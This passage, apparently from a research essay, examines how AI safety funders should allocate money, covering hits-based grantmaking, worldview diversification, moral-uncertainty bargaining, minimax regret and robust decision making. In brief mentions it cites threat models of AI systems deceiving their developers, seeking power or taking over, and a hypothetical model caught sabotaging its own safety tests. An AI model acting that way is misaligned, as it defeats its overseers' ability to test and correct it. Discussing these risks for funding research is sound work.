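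These examples don't cover every grant, so readers can't work out from them what share of the foundation's bets failed or how much the failures cost. Some of the hits also weren't long shots. Baker, for example, was already a leader in his field when the foundation first backed him.

Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that he used to expect the best grants to be either very safe or very risky. He now thinks that grants in between, such as those on housing policy, can do as well. A few successes can produce most of a portfolio's impact even if none of them started with a 90 percent chance of failure.

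The historical cases have a similar weakness, because people chose them already knowing the outcomes. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote. He replied that he hadn't searched a huge number of donors for his examples, since most of those he chose would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists in their area anyway. This helps with the worry about forgotten donors, but it doesn't show how many of the same donors' other projects failed. The Howard Hughes study avoids the problem because it followed nearly everyone the institute appointed in those years, including those it later dropped.

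### Can a funder explain away every failure?

A funder who expects nine out of ten grants to fail won't be troubled by nine failures, and may not be troubled by 20. If each grant has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that 20 in a row all fail is 12 percent. If each has only a 2 percent chance of success, it is 67 percent. So 20 failures should make the funder more worried, but they don't prove that its judgement is bad. For 45 failures in a row, the chances are 0.9 percent and 40 percent, and it becomes hard to blame luck.

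The foundation's giving to criminal justice reform led to such an argument. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, estimated that the $200 million the foundation gave between 2013 and 2021 did noticeably less good than its grants for global health. He was fairly sure the foundation could have realised this sooner. Defenders replied that the aim was to build a movement whose benefits would come later.

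The programme did have early successes. In 2017 Karnofsky credited a grantee with a crucial role in an Illinois law that he expected to reduce the state's prison population by 3,000. But a success can still cost too much, and a funder can keep saying for a very long time that a programme will produce results later.

One remedy is to say in advance what success would look like. Coefficient Giving says it won't fund a project unless it can do this, and its staff often attach predictions to their grants. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzes 743 predictions that staff had marked as true or false. The probabilities were mostly about right, although events that staff considered more than 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, and there were just eight of those.

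Staff were much worse at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't. On a scale where 0 is perfect and answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.25, they scored 0.217. They also usually graded their own predictions. About half of the foundation's predictions were for no more than two years ahead, often about milestones such as hiring staff. These short-term predictions can reveal that a project is going off course, but a project can meet every milestone and still have no effect on the problem.

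### Hits that nobody recognises

Everyone could see that new crop varieties produced more food, but a successful piece of AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe without anyone knowing it would have happened. Long-range predictions won't necessarily help us recognize such a success. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that people often state these predictions too vaguely for anyone to judge later whether they were right.

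Funders therefore look for earlier signs. More than 80 percent of MATS alumni work in AI safety, according to the programme. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the 2026 Hugging Face hack. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the foundation's early AI bets "look quite prescient". He mentioned neither example, but he could point to evidence of this sort. It is good evidence that people want what these organisations produce, but it is much harder to tell whether their work has made a catastrophe less likely.

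This matters most for follow-up funding. In the earlier example, a further million spent on a real hit was worth 20, and a million spent on a new project was worth 10. If the funder isn't sure which projects are hits, follow-up funding is better only when an apparent hit has more than a 50 percent chance of being real. Since only a tenth of the projects are hits, even a test that passes every hit can meet that threshold only if it passes fewer than one in nine of the failures.

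Few tests in AI safety are likely to be that good. A funder who can't identify the winners should keep more of its money for new projects, or give follow-up grants only where the evidence is unusually clear. Berger thinks the enormous potential benefits of preventing a global catastrophe can more than make up for the lack of feedback. Those benefits can justify the first grant, but they don't help the funder choose which grantee should get the next $36 million.

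### When the tail contains harm

A venture capitalist can lose only the money invested, whereas a philanthropist can also make the world worse. Karnofsky notes that he picked his historical examples for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good. One was the funding of the conservative legal movement in the United States, which people will judge very differently. His examples therefore suggest that risky philanthropy can also do enormous harm.

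If the risky grant also has a 5 percent chance of doing 100 units of damage, its expected value falls from 10 to 5, barely more than the safe grant's. A funder who makes 20 such grants has an 88 percent chance of at least one hit and a 64 percent chance of at least one disaster. In AI safety, a grant could do damage by paying for research that mainly makes dangerous systems more capable. If the damage is permanent, later hits may not be able to make up for it.

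Coefficient Giving considers the worst plausible outcome of a grant and asks whether it is acceptable. This should catch obvious dangers, but huge harms may be as hard to foresee as huge successes.

Golden tickets, which let a single reviewer fund a project, raise the chance that a harmful one gets funded. If five reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them will fund it. If any reviewer could veto the project instead, it would go ahead about one time in 3,000. A funder can reasonably let one enthusiast decide when the worst outcome is wasted money, but it should give sceptics a veto over projects that might do serious damage, even though it will lose some hits that way.

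## Worldview diversification

A hits-based funder has to decide what counts as a hit. Preventing 5,000 deaths from malaria, freeing a million hens from cages and making an AI catastrophe slightly less likely could all qualify, and people who agree on the facts may still rank them differently. Coefficient Giving's response is worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each of several plausible sets of moral and empirical assumptions.

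### The foundation's worldviews, from 2016 to now

A worldview, in the sense of Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, combines moral views, such as whether animal suffering matters, with beliefs about facts and about how a funder can best have an effect. Four of them currently guide the foundation:

- Global Health and Wellbeing favours measurable improvements in people's lives, often among the world's poorest.
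- Global Catastrophic Risk aims to prevent unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. The foundation's AI safety grants fit here.
- Scientific and Technological Progress favours discoveries and innovations whose benefits compound over time.
- The Animal-Inclusive worldview counts the welfare of animals as well as people.

The reasons for diversifying have shifted. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky relied heavily on diminishing returns. He thought several worldviews had roughly similar expected value, and that putting all the money behind one would soon use up its best opportunities. He also raised the possibility that some values can't be compared at all, but was unsure what to make of it. At the time, the foundation funded each cause until returns seemed to drop sharply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere, with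 cash transfers to poor people as a rough benchmark.

In 2018 the foundation announced that it would instead divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants. It expected to put at least half of its money into improving the long-term future and about a tenth into "straightforward charity", such as the health charities that GiveWell recommends. It also planned to spend at least $50 million a year on scientific research, mainly for practical reasons such as building expertise and attracting other donors. It has since made science a separate worldview. In its current statement, the foundation gives no percentages and treats the lack of a common scale for values as the strongest argument for diversifying.

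### The case against diversifying

Coefficient Giving accepts that a funder who knew which worldview was right would spend all its money according to that worldview. It also accepts that uncertainty alone isn't enough of a reason to divide the money among worldviews, because a philanthropist can't go bankrupt and so has less need than an investor to hedge.

Karnofsky showed how much good a funder could forgo by diversifying. In 2016 the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100, and campaigns against hen cages could provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. If a hen's year were worth as much as a human's, the campaigns would do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it were worth a hundredth as much, they would still do 100 times as much good, and if it were worth nothing, they would do none. The two causes do about equal good per dollar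 only if the value of a hen's year falls within a narrow range. One of them is therefore probably far better than the other, and a funder who supports both is probably wasting much of the money.

### Values with no common scale

The foundation's main reply is that no neutral calculation can identify the better cause. Suppose a funder is torn equally between two moral views. On the first, a year of human life is worth 100 years of hen life, and on the second it is worth a million. The funder could try to average them:

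- Measured in human years, a hen year is worth 0.01 on the first view and 0.000001 on the second. The average is about 0.005, so a human year is worth about 200 hen years.
- Measured in hen years, a human year is worth 100 on the first view and 1,000,000 on the second. The average is about 500,000 hen years.

The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the answers differ by a factor of 2,500. The foundation described a problem of this kind in 2018. More research on hens might change how much weight the funder gives each view, but it wouldn't show which unit to use.

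Coefficient Giving therefore divides its money among worldviews according to how credible each seems overall. It acknowledges that this will not do the most good by any single standard and that the underlying philosophical position is controversial. Some philosophers think every moral theory can be placed on one universal scale, while others deny it (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025, *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*).

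### Diminishing returns

Even if worldviews can be compared on a common scale, a funder might do best by diversifying. Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. He guessed that in areas like farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good under one of the other nine worldviews, an even split does 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting everything behind the best worldview does 2 × 5 = 10.

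If returns follow a power curve that fits Karnofsky's guess, the funder does the most good by splitting the money unevenly, with about 53 percent going to the best worldview and about 5 percent to each of the others. This split does 15.7 units of good.

The argument fails when one worldview is vastly better, as Karnofsky acknowledged. On the same curve, the return on an extra dollar falls fivefold when spending rises tenfold, but spending must rise about 20,000-fold for the return to fall a thousandfold. If a funder thinks preventing extinction does a thousand times as much good as anything else, diminishing returns won't give it a reason to diversify until it has spent an enormous amount.

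### Option value, learning and resilience

The foundation's other arguments are practical. If its views change, it can expand quickly in an area where it already has staff and contacts. This is a good reason to keep a small programme going, but a weak one for giving it a large budget. In 2016 Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give useful feedback, but rapidly diminishing returns to adding more staff.

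Funders can also apply lessons from one area to another. Work on preventing catastrophes provides little feedback, but in a field like criminal justice reform, a funder can see results within a few years and learn which kinds of grants tend to work. Older fields also show what kinds of institutions a new field might need.

Supporting several causes can also help a funder assess its own judgement. The failure of ten independent long shots is much stronger evidence of bad judgement than the failure of one. Karnofsky warned that this benefit is limited because the same people choose all the causes in much the same way.

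The resilience argument for diversification is mostly about the organisation itself. Coefficient Giving thinks a mix of causes attracts staff with different values, who notice one another's blind spots, and helps outsiders see that the foundation cares about helping others in general. In 2016 Karnofsky said that better morale and recruitment wouldn't be enough on their own to justify diversification.

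None of these practical arguments applies much to a small donor. Karnofsky didn't recommend worldview diversification to someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year.

### Setting the shares

Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for dividing the money. The simplest option is to divide it in proportion to credence, so a donor who thinks a moral theory is 60 percent likely to be right spends 60 percent of the money according to that theory.

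Kaczmarek and colleagues compare this with maximising expected value. In their example, a donor, Jane, is 60 percent confident in a theory on which deworming children does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40 percent confident in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the theories share a scale, and the worse charity under each theory does 1 unit of good per dollar, Jane's first $100 does 340 expected units of good if it all goes to deworming, but 308 if she splits it 60/40. If the theories don't share a scale, these totals are meaningless, and the split looks more reasonable.

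Dividing money in proportion to credence also limits the influence of extreme claims. If Jane considers a theory 1 percent likely, it gets 1 percent of her money, however much its supporters say is at stake, whereas she might give it everything if she maximized expected value.

But splitting money by credence alone can produce foolish results. In another of their examples, Jane is torn equally between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and a theory on which it is wrong to create anyone. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two donations cancel out, whereas malaria nets would do some good on either theory.

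Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine that each theory has a representative who controls a share of the money proportional to Jane's credence in that theory, and that the representatives can make deals. They predict the deal using a rule from the mathematician John Nash. For each possible agreement, they calculate how much each representative gains compared with spending their own share alone, then choose the agreement with the largest product of gains. Gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) beat gains of 2 and 6 (product 12). Jane's representatives agree to spend everything on malaria nets. The rule doesn't need a common scale for the theories, because measuring one theory's gains in units a tenth the size multiplies every product by ten and leaves their order unchanged.

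Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had earlier studied a version that raises each gain to the power of the credence, which gives more weight to more likely theories. They noted that the answer depends on what happens if the bargaining fails, which is hard to specify when the bargainers are imaginary. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that each representative would then spend their own share, but a different assumption would give different results. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to one form of expected value, but in the published version they considered it neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

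A moral parliament is another way to reach compromises. In Newberry and Ord (2021), *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and then vote, and an option with 60 percent of the votes has a 60 percent chance of winning. Suppose 60 delegates favour one project and 40 favour another, each side considers the other's project worthless, and both sides consider a third project 70 percent as good as their own. Under majority rule, the 60 delegates would get their project. Under Newberry and Ord's rule, they can expect only 60 percent of what they want, so they do better by agreeing to the third project.

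A funder can also ask what people with different values would agree to before any of them knew who would control the money. Karnofsky used this idea in 2016. Suppose ten people each have an equal chance of receiving a fortune, and that a tenth of it would do 1 unit of good for any one cause, while the whole fortune would do 2. If the winner will spend everything on one cause, each person has a 10 percent chance of 2 units for their own cause, an average of 0.2. If they agree to share equally, each is certain of 1 unit. Everyone therefore has reason to agree in advance to share, even though the winner will end up doing half as much good for their own cause as they could have done with the whole fortune.

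### The cost of fixed yearly budgets

Dividing money by worldview causes a further problem if each share is fixed year by year. Suppose two managers each run one worldview's budget and have 50 to spend in each of two years. The first can do 3 units of good per unit of money in the first year and 1 in the second. The second can do 1 in the first year and 3 in the second. If both spend 50 a year, each does 150 + 50 = 200 units of good by their own standard.

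If the second manager lends 50 to the first manager in the first year and gets 50 back in the second, each spends 100 when their own opportunities are best and does 300 units of good. Both managers gain, and we can see this without comparing the two kinds of good. They would both gain from any repayment between about 17 and 50, so they still have to agree on an amount, which under Nash's rule is the full 50.

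Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at the grants a funder barely accepts and barely rejects. If the funder gives up 2 units of good in area A to get 10 in area B, and elsewhere gives up 5 units in B to get 3 in A, its choices imply an exchange rate between the two areas. With fixed budgets, this rate changes whenever one area has a good or bad year. The funder could then do more good in both areas by moving money from one to the other in one year and back in the next.

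Sempere regarded trade between worldviews as a makeshift solution, because the exchange rates would depend on things like who negotiates harder. He preferred to estimate the value of progress in one area relative to another, then equalise marginal returns across areas and years. He conceded that such estimates were still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

Replying to Sempere, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the same waste occurs under a single worldview if its yearly budget is fixed. He suggested that each worldview's manager could borrow from that worldview's later budgets. Sempere accepted this but still disliked having arbitrary exchange rates. For a foundation with a large endowment, Ngo's solution seems enough to remove the waste in the two-manager example. The foundation can fix each worldview's total over, say, ten years and let the managers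 decide when to spend it.

Ngo saw a danger in loans between worldviews. People worried about AI might become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the farm animal budget, promising to repay when they become less alarmed. The budgets are separate partly to protect the animal programme in case those worried about AI are completely wrong. Ngo suggested asking borrowers to say in advance what would make them more or less alarmed.

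Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that organisations can't survive if their area's funding swings from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million. Sempere replied that a funder could rebalance every few years. The foundation had said in 2018 that it would keep budgets fairly stable so that staff could plan, and that it might allow deals between worldviews. Sempere's criticism therefore fits the simple version of worldview diversification better than the foundation's actual plans.

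Sempere also imagined a world in which every animal except one koala had died. A funder with a fixed animal budget would spend all of it on the koala. Michael St Jules answered that this confuses a worldview with a cause. People who care about animals usually care about humans too, so they would spend the money on humans. He also objected that Sempere's preferred solution assumes a common scale, which is the point in dispute.

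### From worldviews to threat models

Disputes about AI threat models are mostly about facts, such as whether AI systems will learn to deceive their developers, how suddenly they will improve and whether a given safeguard will hold. Most researchers would agree that a lower chance of catastrophe is better, so they already have a common scale, and the argument from incomparable values gives them no reason to split the money.

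Dividing money in proportion to credence can then be a mistake. Suppose two catastrophes would be equally bad, and a funder assigns 60 percent credence to threat A and 40 percent to threat B. With linear returns, as in the earlier example of 100 researchers, all the money should go to A. With logarithmic returns, a 60/40 split would be right because additional money does less good as funding for a threat grows, not because the split is fair to people who believe in B.

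The arguments from diminishing returns and option value apply more easily to AI safety. A funder with an experienced grantmaker for each major threat can expand its work quickly when new evidence arrives, even if most of its money goes to one threat. Hiring people with different threat models may also help, since a team whose members all share one will hear few good objections to it.

Some disputes fall between disagreements about facts and disagreements about values, because people disagree about what counts as evidence. One researcher trusts a theoretical argument that future systems will seek power, while another distrusts any such argument until someone has demonstrated the behaviour. The foundation noted a similar difficulty in 2018. When people distrust explicit estimates about the far future, evaluating their doubts with another explicit estimate assumes that they are wrong. This is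 a reason not to average the two researchers' probabilities mechanically. But both researchers want to avert the same catastrophe, and later experiments may show which of them judged better, which is not possible in a dispute over how much a hen's life is worth.

Ngo's point about protection also applies to factual disputes. A funder who suspects that the staff on its largest programme are overconfident can reserve some money for people who disagree with them. The reserve guards against bad judgement, so it should shrink if the staff's predictions keep coming true.

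### Extinction against concentration of power

Values matter more when the funder has to compare different kinds of catastrophe. Suppose a budget could cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point or the risk of a permanent worldwide dictatorship by 3 points, and two advisers agree on these figures. The first considers the dictatorship a tenth as bad as extinction, because billions of people would still be alive and many might live decent lives. The second considers it nine tenths as bad, because humanity would lose most of what made its future worth having.

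The first adviser values work on the dictatorship only 0.3 times as much as work on extinction, and the second values it 2.7 times as much. A funder who trusts them equally has the same problem as with the hens. If extinction counts as 1, the dictatorship averages 0.5, and preventing the dictatorship is better (3 × 0.5 = 1.5, against 1). If the dictatorship counts as 1, extinction is 10 for the first adviser and about 1.1 for the second, an average of 5.6, and preventing extinction is better (5.6 against 3). The argument from values therefore does apply here.

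Part of this disagreement may still be factual. The advisers might disagree about how long such a regime would last, or whether anyone could overthrow a ruler whose soldiers are machines. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that trying to lock in today's best guesses for ever could entrench errors that nobody can yet see. An adviser who accepts this might judge even a well-meaning dictatorship to be much more than a tenth as bad as extinction. The funder should settle as many of these questions as it can before treating the rest as a clash of values.

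A funder can also look for work that both advisers like. Suppose a third project, perhaps a treaty that slows the race to build dangerous systems, would cut extinction risk by 0.8 points and the risk of dictatorship by 1.5 points.

| Use of the whole budget | Value to the first adviser | Value to the second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dictatorship only | 0.30 | 2.70 |
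| Half on each | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| The third project | 0.95 | 2.15 |

Both advisers prefer the third project to an even split, although neither ranks it first. Nash's rule also selects this project if returns are linear and each adviser would control half the money without a deal.

The choice between threats can also depend on how much future generations count. For someone who counts only people alive today, an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be about a tenth as bad as extinction. Someone who also counts everyone who might live later could think extinction thousands of times worse. The first person might spend a lot on preventing misuse that wouldn't cause extinction, while the second would spend nearly everything on threats that could kill everyone. But if both worry mainly about misaligned AI and disagree only about whether interpretability or AI control is more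 likely to prevent a takeover, their different values are no reason to divide the money between the two.

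## Regret-based and robust decision rules compared with expected value

Most of the arguments so far depend on probabilities, even if only rough ones. A funder who distrusts every estimate of whether a threat is real or an agenda will work can use decision rules that don't use probabilities. Some of these rules favour splitting effort even when returns are linear, everyone has the same values and nobody expects to learn anything along the way.

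### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose two research agendas address the same threat. If future AI systems resemble today's, spending the whole budget on agenda A lowers the risk of catastrophe by 12 percentage points, and spending it on agenda B doesn't lower the risk at all. If they don't resemble today's, spending it on A has no effect, and spending it on B lowers the risk by 4 points. Spending half the budget on either agenda gives half the reduction.

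To use expected value, the funder needs the probability p that future systems will resemble today's. A has an expected value of 12p and B has an expected value of 4(1 − p), so the funder should put all the money into A if p is above 25 percent and into B if p is below 25 percent.

Under maximin, the funder picks the allocation whose worst result is best. If A gets a share s of the money, the funder removes 12s points in the first future and 4(1 − s) in the second. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when they are equal, which happens when A gets 25 percent. The funder then removes 3 points in either future.

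Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, takes three steps. The funder first finds the best possible result in each future, here 12 and 4. The regret of an allocation is the gap between that result and its own, here 12(1 − s) in the first future and 4s in the second. The funder then picks the allocation whose largest regret is smallest, which gives A 75 percent. (Regret in bandit problems is a different measure, a total loss over many rounds.)

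| Share for A | Points removed if AI resembles today's | Points removed if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 25% (maximin) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 75% (minimax regret) | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 100% | 12 | 0 | 4 |

Maximin gives most of the money to B, the weaker agenda, because B needs three times as much money as A to remove a point of risk. Maximin also can't rank the allocations if we add a third future in which neither agenda works, because every allocation's worst result is then zero. The minimax-regret share stays at 75 percent, because every allocation has zero regret in that future.

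Maximin can also lead a funder to ignore evidence. If test results make an agenda's worst case less likely but don't rule it out, the worst case stays the same, so the choice does too.

### Manski's formula

The economist Charles Manski has applied minimax regret to public policy for two decades. His formula for two options requires only the lowest and highest value each might have. These are L_A and U_A for option A, and L_B and U_B for option B, and s_A is A's share.

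The funder could give too much to A. The regret is largest if A turns out as badly as possible and B as well as possible, and it is then s_A × (U_B − L_A). The funder could also give too little to A, and the largest regret is then (1 − s_A) × (U_A − L_B). Raising A's share increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

s_A = (U_A − L_B) / [(U_A − L_B) + (U_B − L_A)].

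If A is worth between 0 and 12 and B between 0 and 4, giving A 12/16, or 75 percent, of the effort minimizes the largest possible regret. That regret is 3, compared with 4 if A gets all the effort.

The formula applies only if the two ranges overlap, since otherwise one option is certainly better. It also assumes that either option could do its best while the other does its worst. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, sets out a general version in which the funder uses the largest amount by which each option could beat the other. If A fails only when B also does badly, so that B can never beat A by more than 1 point, A's share rises to 12/13, or 92 percent. Agendas that tend to fail together are poor hedges for each other under this rule too.

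Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates the idea with an invented disease, x-pox, that will kill everyone in a community who isn't treated immediately. Doctors know that exactly one of two treatments works, but not which one, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves everybody or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the community, it is certain to save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

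AI safety differs from x-pox because humanity shares one outcome. A funder that splits its money between two agendas can limit how much risk reduction it forgoes, but it can't guarantee that part of humanity will be saved if one agenda fails. Manski sees a similar limit in climate policy, where governments could set different emissions rules for different firms, but all the firms would still face the same climate.

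Manski also recommends repeating the calculation as evidence arrives, which he calls adaptive diversification. In his example, pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under the usual curriculum, but with an added summer programme the average could be anywhere from 0 to 4 years. The programme should therefore start with (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 percent, of pupils. After a year, 90 percent of the pupils in the programme have completed their first grade, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9 years and raises the share to 40 percent. The share then rises to 50, 70 and 100 percent as later results come in.

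The school district learns only because it was already splitting pupils between the two programmes. It never accepts a worse result now to learn something for later, as a funder solving a bandit problem might. A safety funder could also learn from splitting its funding between agendas, but only where results narrow the range of an agenda's possible value.

Ignoring probabilities can lower the expected yield when the funder has good estimates of them. In the earlier bandit example, agenda A reliably yielded 10 a year and agenda B had a 20 percent chance of yielding 30. Manski's formula gives B two thirds of the money, because B could be worth anything from 0 to 30. For a single year, that split yields 7.3 on average, compared with 10 from A alone.

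### Guessed bounds and extra options

A funder who can't estimate probabilities may not be able to estimate bounds either. In the example, minimax regret gives B a 25 percent share when B's highest value is 4 points. That share rises to 50 percent if the highest value is 12, and to 83 percent if an enthusiast persuades the funder that B might remove 60 points. A funder who used expected value and gave that outcome a one-in-a-thousand chance would add only 0.06 points to B's value. Minimax regret therefore rewards people for making extreme claims about their own agendas, unless the funder has an independent way to reject them.

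The result also depends on how the funder measures regret. If it cares about the fraction of the possible benefit it obtains, rather than the number of points it loses, Manski's formula splits the money equally between A and B. The funder then gets at least half of the best possible result if either agenda works. With the 75/25 split, it gets only a quarter if only B works.

A third problem is that adding an option can reverse the choice between two others. Suppose a team has to choose a single agenda, with these values in the two futures:

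| Agenda | AI resembles today's | AI doesn't | Largest regret, D and E only | Largest regret, with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 0 | 9 | – | 8 |

With only D and E available, the team picks D. When someone proposes F, the team switches to E, although it doesn't choose F and has learned nothing new about D or E. F raises the best available payoff in the second future from 6 to 9, so D now falls further short there. Expected value never produces this reversal, because an option's expected value doesn't depend on what else is available.

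A defender of minimax regret could reply that the team does forgo more when F is available. But lists of research agendas are always incomplete, and it would be strange to move money from D to E because someone had written up F, which nobody wants to fund.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for cases in which the parties can't agree on a forecast. Instead of first predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it, they start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

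1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans they could adopt and what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures where a plan succeeds from those where it fails.
4. Everyone compares the plans, weighing their costs against their weaknesses, and may go back to the first step with an improved plan.

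In 2007 RAND used the method to help a Californian water agency whose long-range plan had left out climate change. The plan missed its cost target in 120 of 200 simulated futures, mainly when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, less of the rain reached underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If the agency took the same first steps but reviewed the gap between supply and demand every five years, the plan failed in about 30. The agency chose a version that added some early investment and failed in 25.

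Another team at RAND studied whether a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance would save taxpayers money. Two government agencies had concluded that it wouldn't, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about Congress would have reversed their conclusion.

A safety funder could use the same approach to ask what someone would have to believe to prefer agenda B to agenda A. In this section's first example, that person would have to put the chance that future systems resemble today's below 25 percent. Two advisers who put the chance at 30 and 80 percent can therefore agree to back A without settling their dispute.

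Robust decision making doesn't necessarily favour splitting. Suppose A could be worth 0 to 12 points and B 0 to 4, and analysts test every combination on an even grid. Putting everything on A comes within 1 point of the best possible result in about 91 percent of combinations, compared with only 43 percent for the 75/25 split. If "robust" means coming close to the best result in as many combinations as possible, concentrating is much more robust here. Minimax regret favours the split because it depends only on the most extreme combinations.

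But counting futures implicitly assigns them probabilities. The 91 percent depends on which futures the analysts chose to test, and it would change if they included more in which A does badly. They would also need a model of how research reduces catastrophe risk, and no such model is as trustworthy as a model of a water system.

Warning signs agreed in advance are probably the part of the method that carries over best. A funder could decide now to move money from iterative alignment to AI control if a leading model is caught sabotaging its own safety tests. In the water example, adding regular reviews to the same first steps removed about three quarters of the failures.

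### Tadepalli's simulation

Karthik Tadepalli simulated a risk-averse donor dividing money between two causes to test how close simple rules come to the best split. Within each cause, every extra dollar does the same amount of good, but the donor doesn't know how much. The donor's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the total good done, so a shortfall lowers it more than an equal surplus raises it.

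Tadepalli drew the two causes' values from log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. He used 1,000 draws to find the best split, then compared it with three simple rules:

- Give everything to the cause with the higher average value.
- Divide the money in proportion to each cause's 95th percentile, a stand-in for its highest value. This approximates minimax regret, because Manski's formula gives shares proportional to the highest values when the lowest are zero.
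- Divide the money in proportion to each cause's average value.

He repeated this 1,000 times with different distributions. Giving everything to one cause came nearest to the best split most often, followed by the minimax rule. But when giving everything to one cause was wrong, it was further off. By mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, dividing in proportion to the averages did best and giving everything to one cause did worst.

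These results depend on the settings. When Tadepalli made the donor much less averse to risk, giving everything to one cause had a lower error. When he used the 80th percentile instead of the 95th, the minimax rule did much better than both of the others, which troubled him because the choice of percentile is arbitrary. The simulation also measured how far each rule's split was from the best one, not how much good the donor lost by using it, and a split can be far from the best one even when the donor loses little good.

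More fundamentally, the simulation can't show that a donor should be risk-averse, because it assumes risk aversion. One commenter pointed out that economists accept almost any attitude to risk when people spend money on themselves, but that altruism is supposed to be about the people helped. The commenter compared a 60 percent chance of helping two people with a certainty of helping one of them, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently risk-averse donor picks the second option, but both people would prefer the first, because it gives each of them a 60 percent chance of help instead of 50.

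Tadepalli replied that risk neutrality has strange consequences too. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with each head. The average prize is infinite, so someone who cares only about the average should pay any price to play. The commenter answered that risk aversion doesn't solve this by itself, because the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough.

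As in the argument over the finance analogy, risk aversion makes no difference to a funder whose only aim is to prevent one particular catastrophe. It could matter when a funder compares catastrophes of different sizes, or weighs preventing a catastrophe against saving lives today.

### Wanting to make a difference

People who split their donations often say they don't want to risk achieving nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this is usually aversion to risk in the donor's own contribution rather than in how well the world goes. They imagine a donor choosing between two health charities, each with a 50 percent chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money might cut the chance of achieving nothing from 50 to 25 percent, but it does slightly less good on average if one charity looks better.

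Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show that this attitude can favour an option that is worse for the world. If the donor does nothing, the world will contain 10 units of good after heads and none after tails.

| Choice | World after heads | World after tails | Donor's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none |
| First project | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Second project | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

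With either project, the world has a 50% chance of ending up with 10 units. Otherwise, it ends up with 20 units under the first project and 21 under the second. Anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should choose the second, but a donor who wants to be sure of contributing something may choose the first.

Several such donors can also end up removing less risk in total. Suppose exactly one of two agendas will work, and each of two funders can remove 2 points of risk by putting its whole budget into that one. If each funder backs a different agenda, together they are certain to remove 2 points. If each splits its budget to be sure of contributing, and running two programmes wastes 5 percent of the money, they remove only 1.9 points. Greaves and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that preferences like these can't be purely benevolent, though they don't call them immoral.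 A desire for a meaningful life might explain them.

This attitude would be a reason to avoid AI safety altogether. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Greaves said that someone who wants to be certain of making a difference shouldn't work on extinction risk, because any one person has a minuscule chance of changing the outcome. Aversion to risk in how well the world goes could instead favour such work, since extinction is among the worst outcomes.

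Some philosophers have tried to revise the attitude so that it no longer favours options that are worse for the world. According to *Better difference-making views*, under most of these revisions the comparison between two options can depend on whether a third is available, a weakness shared by minimax regret. These revisions could also support risky bets more strongly than expected value does.

### The optimizer's curse

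A funder who uses expected value should expect to be disappointed by its top choice. Suppose three agendas are all worth exactly zero, and the funder's estimates of their value have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three will average about 0.85, even though the agenda it belongs to is worth zero.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The more options a funder compares and the larger the errors in its estimates, the more it tends to overestimate the winner. The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, because luck then has less influence on which one comes first. Smith and Winkler confirmed this pattern in a 2007 correction to their simulation results.

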